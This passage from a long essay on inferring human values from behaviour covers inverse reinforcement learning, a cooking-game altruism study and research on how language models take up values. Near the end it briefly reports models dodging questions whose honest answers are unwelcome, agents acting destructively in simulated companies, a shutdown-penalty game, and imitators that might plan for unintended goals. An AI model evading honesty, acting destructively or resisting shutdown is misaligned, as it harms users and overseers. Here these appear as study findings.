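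The observer must also assume a *discount factor*, which is how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured errors on a scale where 0 means that the inferred and true reward functions rank all ways of behaving in the same order, and 0.5 means that they are almost unrelated. They proved that if the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, the error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5. The same is true of mistakes about how actions lead to consequences.

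Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the observer assumes a reward tomorrow is worth 0.99 of the same reward today. He could then add a clause to the tea drinker's reward function so that choosing tea subtracts 990,000 points today and adds 1,000,000 tomorrow. Under his assumption these amounts cancel exactly, so her choices give him no reason to leave the clause out. But if her true discount factor is 0.98, tomorrow's points are worth only 980,000 today. The clause then makes tea worse by 10,000 points, far more than the 2 points by which she prefers it.

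No sensible engineer would include such a clause, which is the main limitation of the result. It concerns what an observer can guarantee when every possible reward function is a candidate, and does not estimate how large the error would typically be. Skalse and Abate suggest that narrowing the candidates could restore some guarantees, provided the true reward function is still among them.

They also proved that a tiny change in the observed behaviour can correspond to an almost complete reversal of the reward function. For example, someone who picks tea 50.1 per cent of the time and someone who picks it 49.9 per cent of the time behave almost identically, but according to the noisy-choice model they have opposite preferences. Confusing the two does little harm if both are nearly indifferent, but a lot if they care a great deal and choose very erratically. We cannot tell from the record of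 their choices which is the case.

The experimental evidence is milder. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite an experimental study in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced them. So improving these models seems worthwhile, even though a nearly correct model isn't guaranteed to give a nearly correct reward.

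### What a clone avoids and what it gives up

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even perfect knowledge of how a person behaves is not enough to identify what that person wants. A behavioural clone avoids this problem because it only has to learn to do what the tea drinker does. It never divides her conduct into aims and errors, so it cannot get that division wrong.

This can make cloning the safer method. If a machine that runs errands for the smoker applies the noisy-choice model, it infers that she likes cigarettes and buys them every morning, as someone who acted perfectly on that preference would. A clone buys them on 88 mornings out of 100. The clone has copied her failing, but the first machine has mistaken the failing for her goal and pursues it more consistently than she did.

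The drawback is that a clone can outperform the person it copies only by accident. Armstrong and Mindermann list outperforming people among the reasons for inferring a reward function, along with coping with new environments. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) likewise observes that an inferred reward function remains useful when the new setting differs mildly from the old one, for instance by containing situations the observed person never faced.

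Suppose the tea drinker's machine has to order for her in a café that has run out of both tea and coffee. A machine that had correctly inferred that she likes hot drinks without much sugar could use that to choose something else. A clone will also order something, and it may guess well if it has learned from many other people's breakfasts. But its training rewarded it only for matching choices between tea and coffee, so of two clones that matched them equally well, one could order her a mint infusion and the other a milkshake.

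## The cooking game: a machine that inferred altruism from play

If an inferred reward function is right, a machine can use it in situations that nobody in the recordings faced. *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with recordings of real people playing a game. The University of Washington researchers, whose work ScienceBlog reported, wanted an alternative to writing one moral code for every AI system. Cultures differ in their values, so the researchers proposed that a machine should learn the values of the people around it, as a child does. They tested the idea on altruism, the tendency to help others even when it means giving something up.

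### Sixty seconds to make soup

Three hundred American adults, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino, played a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Each player controlled a cook who had 60 seconds to make as many onion soups as possible. Each soup took three onions and earned ten points. In the first round, the player's onions were close to the stove, while a second cook in the kitchen next door had to walk much further. Players could save the other cook the walk by leaving an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the kitchens, but this left less time for their own soups. Players didn't know that the other cook was a computer program. It displayed an exclamation mark to signal for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed.

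Latino players gave away an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, compared with 0.14 for White players. If the groups did not really differ, a gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand experiments.

### How the play became a reward function

The researchers cut the first round into short recordings. Each began when a player picked up an onion and ended when the player put it in the pot or on the bridge. About one in six recordings (476 of 2,958) ended at the bridge. The researchers inferred one reward function from the Latino players' recordings and another from the White players'. For comparison, they inferred two more from a cook who shares every onion and a cook who shares none.

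Each reward function was a small neural network. It took in 18 numbers describing nine features of the kitchen, such as where the cook was standing, whether there was an onion on the bridge and whether the other cook was holding one. It gave out a single number, the reward for being in that situation. These rewards were arbitrary to begin with, and training improved them by repeating three steps:

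1. An agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can under the current reward function.
2. A program compares how often the agent gets into each situation with how often the players did.
3. The program raises the reward for situations that the players were in more often than the agent, and lowers it for those the agent was in more often.

In the third step, the push on the reward for a situation *s* is

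μ_players(*s*) − μ_agent(*s*),

where μ is the expected number of visits to *s*. Suppose, with invented figures, that players stand at the bridge with an onion 0.16 times per trip and the agent does so 0.05 times. The difference is +0.11, so the reward for standing there goes up, and in the next cycle the agent goes there more often. Once the agent moves around the kitchen as the players did, the differences disappear and the rewards settle.

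Both inferred reward functions gave a high value to onions in the cook's own pot, which is the point of the game. The function inferred from Latino players gave a higher value than the other function to an onion on the bridge and to the other cook holding an onion. The program had no information that sharing was good or that the groups differed in how much they shared.

### The sharing ratio and the new kitchens

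To compare the reward functions, the researchers worked out how much reward each one gives along a typical trip to the bridge and a typical trip to the pot. They rescaled the rewards, averaged them over the steps of each trip, and divided:

sharing ratio = average reward on a sharing trip / average reward on a cooking trip

If the rescaled rewards were 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on the way to the bridge and 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 on the way to the pot, the ratio would be 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. A higher ratio means the reward function gives more weight to sharing. The ratio was highest for the cook who shares everything, followed by the Latino players, then the White players, then the cook who shares nothing.

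This ordering is reassuring, but training nearly guarantees it, because the program adjusted each reward function until the agent behaved like the group it was trained on. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that machines trained simply to mimic each group would also have reproduced its average behaviour. The ratio is also an imperfect measure of altruism. Even the cook who never shares scores above zero, because both trips involve carrying an onion, which earns some reward.

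The researchers then moved the cook, the onions and the counters to make six new kitchens. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more in two and about the same number in one. They left the reward functions unchanged, and the Latino one produced the higher sharing ratio in all six kitchens. A clone might have done worse here if it had learned only the route to the bridge's old position. But the researchers report no comparison with a clone, so it is hard to say how much inferring rewards helped. The result is also not very surprising, because a reward function that assigns value to an onion on the bridge does so wherever the bridge is.

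### From onions to money

In a more ambitious test, the agents had to decide whether to give money away. The University of Washington (2025) described this as a way to see whether they had learned "a general set of values for altruism". The richer agent starts with 5 units of money and the poorer agent with 2. At each of 100 steps, both pay 1 or 2 units in expenses, and the richer agent either keeps its money or gives away 1 unit. Every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the richer agent receives 5, 10 or 15 units, while the poorer agent receives only 2. On average, the richer agent earns about 1.25 units a step and spends 1.2, so it has little to spare. The poorer agent earns about 0.25 and would soon run out of money without help.

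There are no onions in this task, so the researchers had to translate. They treated "the other cook has an onion" as a case of "the other agent has the resource", and "onions in the pot" as a case of "I have the resource". They say that they made this connection by hand. The rewards they carried over were:

| Reward function inferred from | Other agent has money | Agent itself has money |
|---|---|---|
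| Cook who shares nothing | 0 | 1 |
| White players | 0.08 | 1 |
| Latino players | 0.27 | 1 |
| Cook who shares everything | 1 | 1 |

They added a penalty of 1 point for running out of money. Each agent then practised the new task 100,000 times to find a strategy that earned it as much reward as possible. The agent with the Latino players' rewards gave more often than the one with the White players' rewards. The agents tended to give when they had plenty and the other had run out.

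An agent that runs out of money loses 2 points per step: the 1 point it would otherwise earn, plus the penalty. Suppose that a gift keeps the other agent from running out of money for one extra step, and that with probability *p* it later leaves the giver without money for one extra step. Giving is worthwhile if the giver's reward for each step the other agent has money is greater than 2*p*. With a reward of 0.08, the agent should give only if the risk is below 4 per cent, while with a reward of 0.27 it should accept any risk below 13.5 per cent. The agent with the higher reward will therefore give more often, wherever the reward values came from.

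The donation task confirms that an agent rewarded when someone else has money will give some away. No people took part, so it does not test whether those who shared more onions would also give more money. Oliveira and colleagues suggest testing this next, and say that if people behaved differently from the agents, the agents would be culturally misaligned. They have reason to be cautious, because in research they cite, Maasai men from East Africa played a standard economic game about trust differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local tradition of gifts.

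The translation also involved a choice about what altruism is. The researchers kept the reward for the other cook *having* an onion but left out the reward for an onion being on the bridge, which is closer to a reward for the act of giving. Someone who enjoys giving and someone who wants others to be better off may behave alike in the kitchen. But if a third person offered to pay the poorer agent's expenses, only the one who enjoys giving would be disappointed.

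### What the kitchen left out

The nine features do not include the exclamation mark, the scores or how far the other cook had to walk. Oliveira and colleagues hope the reward functions may capture some of the players' sense of fairness, since players with the easier kitchen were helping someone with a harder one. But the other cook had the longer walk in every recording used for training. If the two kitchens became equal, a player who shared out of fairness would stop, but the inferred reward for the other cook holding an onion would not change.

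Some players may also have shared for reasons that have little to do with altruism, such as to find out what the bridge did or to make the exclamation marks stop. Players who shared gave up points but no money, because everyone recruited through the main platform received $2 for about ten minutes, however many soups they made. The researchers did not record players' beliefs or intentions, and they accept that the difference between the groups might change if sharing cost money.

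The theorem that behaviour alone cannot determine a reward function also applies to the cooking game. The researchers got an answer because they made assumptions that narrowed the possibilities. Their method assumes that players mostly do what serves their goals, so it treats a player who meant to help but ran out of time as someone who preferred cooking to helping. Before starting, players had to show that they could move around, carry ingredients to the stove and deliver a soup. The paper's list of these skills does not mention the bridge, so some players who never shared may not have understood how to use it.

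The experiment is still modest evidence for step 2, because the program recovered something like a value from behaviour. It inferred from movements alone that one group put more weight on the other cook's onions. But the researchers already suspected that the groups differed in altruism, and they built a game with one obvious way to be altruistic. A program that had to discover that altruism was the thing to look for would face a much harder problem.

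The experiment supports step 4 to a similar extent. The reward function guides what the agent does when nobody prompts it, and the agent gives up soups to help. In the kitchen, this behaviour is closer to holding a value than anything a questionnaire could show about a chatbot. But the agent has no view about why the other cook should have onions, and it would keep delivering them to a cook whose pot was full.

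### What one minute of help did

In the second round, players moved to the kitchen with the long walk. A randomly chosen half had a neighbour who left onions for them on the bridge, and the rest had one who never shared. In the third round, everyone returned to the easier kitchen.

Players who had received help at least doubled their sharing between the first round and the third. Those who had not shared about as much as before, even though they too had just experienced the long walk. Proportionally, a minute of help from a stranger increased sharing by at least as much as the difference between the two cultural groups. Latino players still tended to share more in the third round, but the gap was no longer statistically significant.

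The players' values need not have changed just because their generosity changed in a minute. Many people think they should help those who help others, and a person can hold that principle steadily while her behaviour varies with how people treat her. This is a better interpretation than treating a value as a fixed amount of generosity, which would make so quick a change troubling. The kindness may also have taught players what the bridge was for, or that sharing was normal in this game.

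The reward functions could not have distinguished between these explanations, because the researchers inferred the reward functions from the first round only, and none of the nine features records what happened earlier. If they had used the third round instead, the program would have inferred that the players who had received help cared more about the other cook's onions in general, since it had no way to represent gratitude.

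### Whose value is an average?

Oliveira and colleagues use "culture" to mean the values, norms and behaviours that a social group shares. The averages of 0.24 and 0.14 do not show that the members of either group had a common level of altruism. The standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.21, each more than twice the difference between the averages. Based on the published statistics, a player's group accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in first-round sharing, and the rest is between people in the same group.

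Pooling the recordings hides differences between people. Suppose everyone in one village gives away one onion in six, while in another village one person in six gives away every onion and the others give none. If everyone picks up the same number of onions, a program that receives only the pooled recordings would infer the same reward function for both villages. That function would describe the first village's custom of modest generosity, but it would describe nobody in the second, where people disagree about giving.

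The averages may also reflect the players' gender. In a supplement to their paper, Oliveira and colleagues report that men shared more than women in the first round, and that this difference was twice as large as the one between the cultural groups. About 48 per cent of the Latino players were men, compared with 22 per cent of the White players. If the two effects are additive, gender would account for about a third of the gap between the groups. Latino players still shared significantly more after the researchers adjusted for gender, age and politics. But the researchers trained the agents on the recordings without adjusting for these factors, so the "Latino" agent probably learned some of its generosity from the higher proportion of men.

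The researchers expected Latino players to share more because earlier work describes Latinos as more collectivist and White Americans as more individualist. In *Essentializing the binary self*, Martínez Mateo, Cabanis and colleagues (2013) criticise neuroscience that draws on this tradition for treating cultures as simple opposites with fixed natures. Oliveira and colleagues say that people continually reshape culture, which is hard to reconcile with a single number inferred from one minute of play. The players in both groups were also American residents who do paid tasks online, and "Latino" covered anyone with ancestors from Latin America.

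Rajesh Rao, the senior author, told the University of Washington that the approach should scale with more data and more variety, and that a company could tune a model to a culture's values before deploying it there. More data would make the averages more precise, but the company still wouldn't know whether the people it serves are close to the average, or whether a machine should adopt local norms at all.

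### Children who hand over fruit

The comparison with children comes mainly from co-author Andrew Meltzoff, a developmental psychologist. He told the University of Washington that parents model sharing rather than drill their children in it, so values are "more 'caught' than 'taught'". The team drew inspiration from an earlier experiment with 96 infants aged 19 months, reported in *Altruistic food sharing behavior by human infants after a hunger manipulation* (Barragan, Brooks and Meltzoff, 2020).

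An experimenter held up a piece of fruit and either dropped it, apparently by accident, and reached for it in vain, or threw it down on purpose and did not try to get it back. When he reached for it, 23 of 48 infants picked up a piece and gave it to him at least once, although they could have eaten it. Only 1 of 48 did so when he had thrown the fruit down and did not reach for it. Half of the infants came just before a meal or snack, so that they would want the fruit more, and many of them still gave it away.

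Infants from Asian and Latino families gave more often, but parents described only 4 of the 96 infants as Asian, 6 as Hispanic or Latino, and another 14 as multiracial. Barragan and colleagues urge caution about this result and add that they had no information on the families' income or social class. The experiment also did not observe how any infant had learned to share. Nobody in the laboratory demonstrated giving, so the infants brought the tendency with them, and it is a reasonable guess that they learned it from their families.

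Even if the guess is right, the analogy with the cooking agents is loose. The agents were given a list of nine features that included the important ones, but a child has to work out for herself which details matter, such as that her mother gave the neighbour soup because he was ill. She can also ask. And she has wants of her own before she learns to share, so giving away a strawberry means giving up something she wants, whereas the agent's only goals are the ones the researchers inferred from the players.

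### Naming the values first

Other researchers make the choice of values explicit. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that rewards inferred from behaviour usually have no stated link to any particular value. They therefore begin with a list of named values that matter in some setting. Their program learns what each value means there, as a score for how well a situation or action fits it, and how much weight each agent gives to each value. The agent's overall reward is the weighted sum:

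*R* = *w*₁*R*₁ + *w*₂*R*₂ + …

Suppose the list for choosing a route contains speed and saving fuel. Route A scores 0.9 for speed and 0.2 for fuel, and route B scores 0.5 and 0.9. A driver who gives speed a weight of 0.7 and fuel a weight of 0.3 gets 0.69 from A and 0.62 from B, so she takes A. A driver who weights them equally gets 0.55 from A and 0.70 from B, so he takes B. An observer who knows the scores can learn something about each driver's weights from the route they take.

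This is clearer than deciding afterwards that a reward for onions represents altruism. It also lets two people agree on what a value means and disagree about how much it matters. But the observer can separate the weights people give to different values only if those values sometimes conflict. If the fastest route always saved the most fuel, both drivers would take it, and their choices would not show which of them cared about fuel. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues had a similar problem in one of their two tests, a simulation based on Shanghai's road network, where correlations between the values made the weights harder to learn.

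Both tests used simulated agents. The method assumes that values mainly guide an agent's behaviour, so in effect it takes step 1 for granted. If researchers applied it to Quinn's radio man with a list of music, news and company, it would presumably search for the mixture of the three that best explained his behaviour, although he cares about none of them.

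## Language models trained to predict human text: which values they take up

The cooking agents could learn only what their nine features allowed, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' route-choosing program needed a list of values before it started. A language model starts without such a list. In pretraining it learns only to predict the next word, so it will pick up facts about values only if they improve its predictions.

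### Guessing who wrote the letter

Suppose a model has to complete a letter to a local newspaper: "The council wants to fell the old oak to widen the road. I call that ___." Suppose also (the figures are invented) that half the people who write such letters care most about the tree and half about the traffic. Of those who care most about the tree, 90 per cent would write "shameful" and 10 per cent "sensible". For those who care most about the traffic, the percentages are reversed. A model with no other information about the writer should give each word a probability of 50 per cent.

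Now suppose the letter opens with "My grandfather used to sit under it", a remark that tree lovers are four times as likely to make. The probability that a tree lover wrote the letter rises to 80 per cent, and the best prediction for "shameful" becomes

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

If the penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right word, a model that always predicts 50 per cent has an average penalty of 0.69 on letters like this one, and a model that takes the grandfather into account has an average penalty of 0.57. Training therefore favours models that detect what a writer cares about, as with the drivers at the crossing.

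Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, put this in a general form. Each writer is in some hidden state *z*, which includes beliefs, goals and emotions. The probability of an utterance *u* in a context *c* is an average over all the states the writer might be in:

*p*(*u* | *c*) = ∫ *p*(*u* | *c*, *z*) *p*(*z* | *c*) d*z*

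In the example, *z* can be either tree lover or motorist. The training text doesn't label *z*, so a model can only infer it from the words. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for representing both groups' values, but not for favouring either.

### What people write and what they do

Text contains much more about what people praise and condemn than about what they do, and the two can differ a good deal, as Bardi and Schwartz found for benevolence. A driver who rolls through stop signs, for example, seldom writes about it but may well post a complaint about a neighbour who does the same.

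This partly helps the argument from imitation. Step 3 requires values that people accept as their own, and the unwilling addict's diary can show that he hates the drug, while a record of his purchases cannot. The tea drinker's diary could also settle whether she likes tea or perversely drinks what she dislikes. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because writing is behaviour too and she might always write the opposite of what she means. But the assumption that people mostly mean what they write is easier to accept than most assumptions about their mistakes. The disadvantage is that people also write to impress, sell things and win arguments.

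*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) provides some indirect evidence that models learn the difference between ideals and practice. The researchers combined 38 statements of human rights with 213 social identities to get 8,094 claims, such as that poor people have the right to own property. Four pretrained models wrongly rejected or misjudged an average of 11.97 per cent of the claims, and their chatbot versions 9.85 per cent. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", all the models made significantly fewer errors.

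Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that the models have learned people's aspirations against bias. The models may also have learned some facts, because "have the right" is partly a claim about the law, and that claim is false for some groups in some countries. Rejecting it does not imply approval of the injustice. On either interpretation, the models respond differently to how things are and how people think they should be, a distinction that a steering log does not contain.

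Text also describes what people do, and models can misinterpret that behaviour. In an experiment in *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), models learned that people had chosen, for example, 28 units of an invented currency called Tenits over 26 units of another called Tanas. Someone who wanted the larger number would have made the same choice. But the models then favoured Tenits in their own choices, and in every reviewed explanation, ChatGPT-4o inferred that people preferred the currency itself. The models had effectively attempted step 2 and inferred the wrong preference. The effect on the models' choices was almost as large as when people really did prefer one currency (0.72 standard deviations against 0.82), though it shrank as copying became more costly.

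### A mixture of outlooks

Because people disagree in what they write, the pretrained model in the oak example learns to continue letters from both sides. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests on models, describes a 2023 experiment by Simmons in which models changed their moral justifications to suit the political identity mentioned in the prompt, which Simmons called "moral mimicry". There may be no single answer to what such a model values, because that depends on whose writing the prompt resembles.

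Post-training reduces this variety. Kang and colleagues compared seven pretrained models with their *instruction-tuned* versions, which had been post-trained to be assistants. Using five collections of conversations, from Reddit threads to dialogues about practical tasks, they measured the probability each model assigned to what a human speaker actually wrote next. The pretrained models assigned about the same probability to people's sentences as to sentences they had generated themselves. The tuned models assigned a much higher probability to their own sentences than to people's, as we would expect if they had learned to write as one character and had become worse at predicting everyone else.

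There are also many moral questions on which most writers agree. To find out whether pretrained models already contain these shared judgements, Alizadeh and colleagues used a method called *Internal Coherence Maximization*. A program labels claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice" true or false, starting with a few random labels. It then keeps changing labels in search of a set with a high score, which depends on two things:

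- how well the pretrained model can predict each label from the claim and all the other labels
- how few of the labels contradict one another.

The program gets no human judgements to learn from. On 2,024 claims about everyday ethics, its labels still matched those of human raters at least 81 per cent of the time with each of the four models. When the researchers simply asked one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, it did barely better than chance. The method also improved accuracy on a second benchmark, but much more for some kinds of question than for others:

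| Kind of question | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Was this everyday act clearly wrong? | 65% → 86% | 67% → 96% |
| Which of two events is more pleasant? | 52% → 60% | 49% → 60% |

A likely explanation is that the models have learned from text how people use words such as "polite" and "wrong", so labels that fit this usage are the easiest to make coherent. Models may therefore have less to learn about conventional morality in post-training than we might assume. But the second benchmark's creators took their short scenarios from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and discarded cases on which raters disagreed. A high score therefore shows that a model can represent what these people agree about, which even someone who despised conventional morality could do.

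### Love, freedom and the base model

If predicting human text led every model to the same human values, models that two companies pretrained on enormous amounts of it should have similar values. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten leading *reward models*, the scoring models that engineers train on raters' choices. A reward model usually starts out as an existing language model, and each of these ten started from either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama.

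The researchers had each reward model score every word and word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, they had found that a Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest. A Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same human choices, scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

To check whether this result held more broadly, they used 54 versions of the question and a list of words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. *Agency* words, such as "success" and "skills", relate to individual goals, while *communion* words, such as "friends" and "love", relate to other people. Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the *worst* thing ever, so the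 models were not just favouring familiar words. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, the ten top-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models.

The same split appeared in the probabilities that the pretrained Gemma and Llama models gave to these words, before any post-training. Christian and colleagues also searched the whole shared vocabulary for the largest differences between tuned versions of the two models. If Gemma gives a word probability *p* and Llama gives it *q*, the word's score is

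½(*p* + *q*)(log *q* − log *p*).

The first factor keeps meaningless fragments from scoring highly. If *p* were 0.05 and *q* were 0.5 for "Freedom" (invented figures), its score would be about 0.63. A fragment with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a billion would have a larger ratio between them, but its score would be practically zero. Of the more than 85,000 words and fragments actually scored, "Freedom" had the highest score, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes.

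Chatbots can inherit such differences twice. Reward training approximately multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that depends on its reward *r*:

π_new(*y* | *x*) ∝ π_base(*y* | *x*) × e^(β*r*(*x*, *y*))

Here β is the weight on the reward. If the base model makes "Freedom" twice as probable as "Love", the reward for "Love" must be higher by (ln 2)/β just to make them equally probable. A reward model built from the same base may well give "Freedom" the higher reward, which would widen the gap.

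To test how much preference data would remove the difference, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical data. With about 77,000 human choices, the gap narrowed for roughly the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In tests with other amounts of data, roughly 100,000 choices mostly removed it. Models that started from Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, still differed from both others after 100,000. Two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 choices also kept a large gap between them, though the training method was designed to preserve more of the base model.

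One-word answers are a narrow test, so a high score for "Freedom" shows little about what a chatbot would do for someone's freedom. The researchers also did not identify what in pretraining caused the difference. But their results show that "human text" is too vague a description of what a model imitates, because the outcome depends on which texts a company uses and how it trains on them.

### Where a chatbot gets its stances

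*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed models through post-training to see when their answers to controversial questions changed. Post-training usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, which is behavioural cloning of example answers, and then moves to training on raters' choices.

The researchers asked 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, at many points during training. Another model, GPT-4o, classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 and agreed with 92 per cent of the classifications.

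The researchers trained four pretrained models from the Llama and Qwen families on one of two sets of examples. WildChat contains real conversations between people and an OpenAI chatbot, while Alpaca consists of artificially generated tasks and answers. On immigration, WildChat raised the probability that the smaller Llama model would answer neutrally by 0.38, with most of the change in the first tenth of the training. Alpaca barely changed that probability but raised the probability of supportive answers by 0.15. The examples leaned the same way, as 72.3 per cent of the relevant ones in WildChat were neutral and 67 per cent of those in Alpaca were supportive.

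No company or researcher had compiled these examples to teach views on immigration. The answers also came from software, so at this stage the models were imitating other models more than people. WildChat's neutrality probably comes from the cautious style of OpenAI's chatbot, and OpenAI had its own reasons for caution. A trace of human values may remain in such data, but it has passed through at least one company's decisions.

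The second stage usually changed the stances less. In two widely used datasets, the preferred and rejected answers mostly took similar positions and differed in tone or length. Bhatia and colleagues therefore generated pairs of opposing answers to 9,453 prompts. One training method then raised the probability of support for immigration by 0.53 in a model that already leaned that way. Another, which penalises a model for moving far from its starting point, had little effect.

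They describe the effect of ordinary preference data as minimal, which seems too strong. Their results include increases of 0.20 and 0.27 in support for action on climate change, larger than Alpaca's effect on immigration. Their experiments also start after pretraining, so they cannot show how much of a model's outlook was already present. Christian and colleagues found the gap between love and freedom in models that their makers had already fine-tuned. A few thousand examples may change how a model answers a question about immigration without changing many of the associations it learned in pretraining.

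### A poor mirror of humanity

If language models mirror humanity, as people sometimes say they do, their answers should vary about as much as people's do. *Do LLMs Have Values?* tests this by comparing 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international poll. Each model answered 150,000 queries across 625 scenarios, and the researchers scored both models and people on Schwartz's ten values.

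The models did not resemble the people of any country. The ten-value profiles of the leading closed models, which companies offer only as a service, were on average 0.984 units from the human mean. The average was 0.752 for leading open models, which anyone can download, and the human baseline was 0.527. About half of the representative models also gave less varied answers than any national group.

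The researchers divided the survey's respondents into five types. They report that most leading models came closest to the rarest type, which made up 10.5 per cent of people and scored high on stimulation, power and self-direction. They call this type a socially endorsed extreme, and think that pretraining text and human raters probably both favour the values people present most positively. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and "socially endorsed" is an awkward description of people who value power so highly.

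The models also differ from one another more than the general description suggests. Nine of the 12 closed models in the paper's main comparison matched the rare type, but six of them came from OpenAI. Only one of the ten open models matched it. Claude Opus 4.6 was 15 per cent further from the human mean than the baseline, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was 186 per cent further.

It is also misleading to compare the variety of the models' answers with the variety in the survey, because the researchers asked each model the same kinds of question many times, whereas the survey asked many people once. One person asked repeatedly would probably give consistent answers too, and nobody would criticise her for failing to reflect the range of views in her country. A better reason to object to the models' lack of variety is that millions of people talk to the same few chatbots, so they keep encountering a few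 characters when they might have encountered many different people.

Kang and colleagues' results suggest that pretrained models come closer to mirroring human values, though they reflect people who write, in proportion to how much of their writing companies collect. Post-training then narrows the range of answers. *Do LLMs Have Values?* compares models before and after instruction tuning and finds that the tuned versions have more tightly clustered values, and that the direction in which those values shift depends on the training recipe. A chatbot therefore takes up only a selection of humanity's values. Whether that selection is good is a separate question, since an accurate reflection of humanity would also include cruelty.

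### Making models do the work they choose

So far the evidence mostly shows that models represent values and express them in answers. Holding a value would also mean acting on it even when that means giving something up. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this by making 20 models choose between tasks and then do the one they chose.

In one experiment, models could do a shorter or longer version of the same task, such as converting 40 or 80 temperatures. They chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors, even when the output was equally long. More capable models generally showed a larger difference. In another experiment, models picked which of two questions to answer, and they strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would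 be unwelcome. Other things being equal, a model would pick the other question about 86 per cent of the time, a difference of 310 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. Companies train assistants to be honest, but a model that avoids awkward questions without ever lying has learned an odd version of honesty.

Wang and colleagues also looked for cycles of choices that violate Houthakker's condition. On the questions, more capable models had fewer cycles (correlation −0.67). The evidence was weaker on professional tasks, such as those in real estate or finance. Some models tended to pick an option because of its position on the page, and the trend was no longer statistically significant once the researchers excluded the models that did this most. Wang and colleagues also cite a study by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate coherence in models' choices.

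Coherence would not be enough to show that a model holds values, since Quinn's radio man could be perfectly coherent. The models had to do the work they chose, which makes the choice more like a shopper's purchase than a survey answer. But eating a bad apple is unpleasant for the shopper, and nobody knows whether sorting 80 words is any worse for a model than sorting 40. Some of the choices may reflect only which text a model produces most readily. For instance, the models almost always picked questions that the researchers had built from what models write when they can write anything.

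Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences emergent because the training objectives do not obviously explain them. But pretraining also has an objective, predicting human text, and people write a great deal about how boring tedious work is. A model that avoids alphabetising may have learned that from people. The researchers acknowledge that they could not check this because they had no pretrained models to compare. They also did not give the tasks to people.

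*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) tests whether models will give something up. As Wang and colleagues describe it, a model plays a game for points in which earning the maximum brings a penalty, such as being shut down. A player that cared about avoiding the penalty should accept fewer points, and fewer still as the penalty becomes more severe. This is a better test of whether a model holds a value than asking it about shutdown, though Wang and colleagues object that the models only state preferences and never face the consequences. A model could also be playing the part of someone who fears being shut down, because it was trained on many stories about such characters.

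Another way to test whether a model cares about an outcome is to offer that outcome as a reward. Zhou and Ackerman, in a study that Wang and colleagues cite, tried to use models' preferences as an incentive for better work and found no reliable effect. People will often work harder to get something they want. The result therefore suggests that the models' preference rankings, however orderly, do not motivate them as wants motivate people.

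Studies that compare what models say with what they do suggest the same thing. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), Wang and colleagues use situations from Reddit posts and find that different models state nearly identical values, agreeing much more than people do, but often choose actions that don't match those values. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that carry out tasks on their own, reports that this gap widens sharply when models act as agents. Some models that do well on tests of moral judgement act destructively in simulated companies when their goals conflict or others put pressure on them.

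People fail in these ways too, as the potato-chip eater did, and we do not conclude that they have no values. Some of the models' values are also fairly stable. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, prompts describing social or economic pressure easily changed how models scored on power, stimulation and hedonism, but had little effect on benevolence and on *universalism*, a concern for the welfare of all people and nature. However, the models were answering survey questions, and stable answers about benevolence are weaker evidence than stable behaviour. The evidence so far supports calling some models' dispositions consistent, but it gives much less support to the claim that imitation has made them hold the moral values they express so well.

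### Whether a perfect imitator would have goals

These tests cover existing models, but an imitator good enough to reproduce whole careers of human decisions might be different. A clone does not have to separate people's aims from their errors, which seemed an advantage in the tea drinker's case. The AI researcher David Krueger argued in a 2019 post, *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, that a very good clone might separate them internally anyway, and get it wrong.

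He argues that because people make many decisions by planning, a flexible system that looks for a simple way to reproduce those decisions should arrive at something like a planning process. That process will probably not be exactly the right one, so the result might be a machine that plans for goals nobody has.

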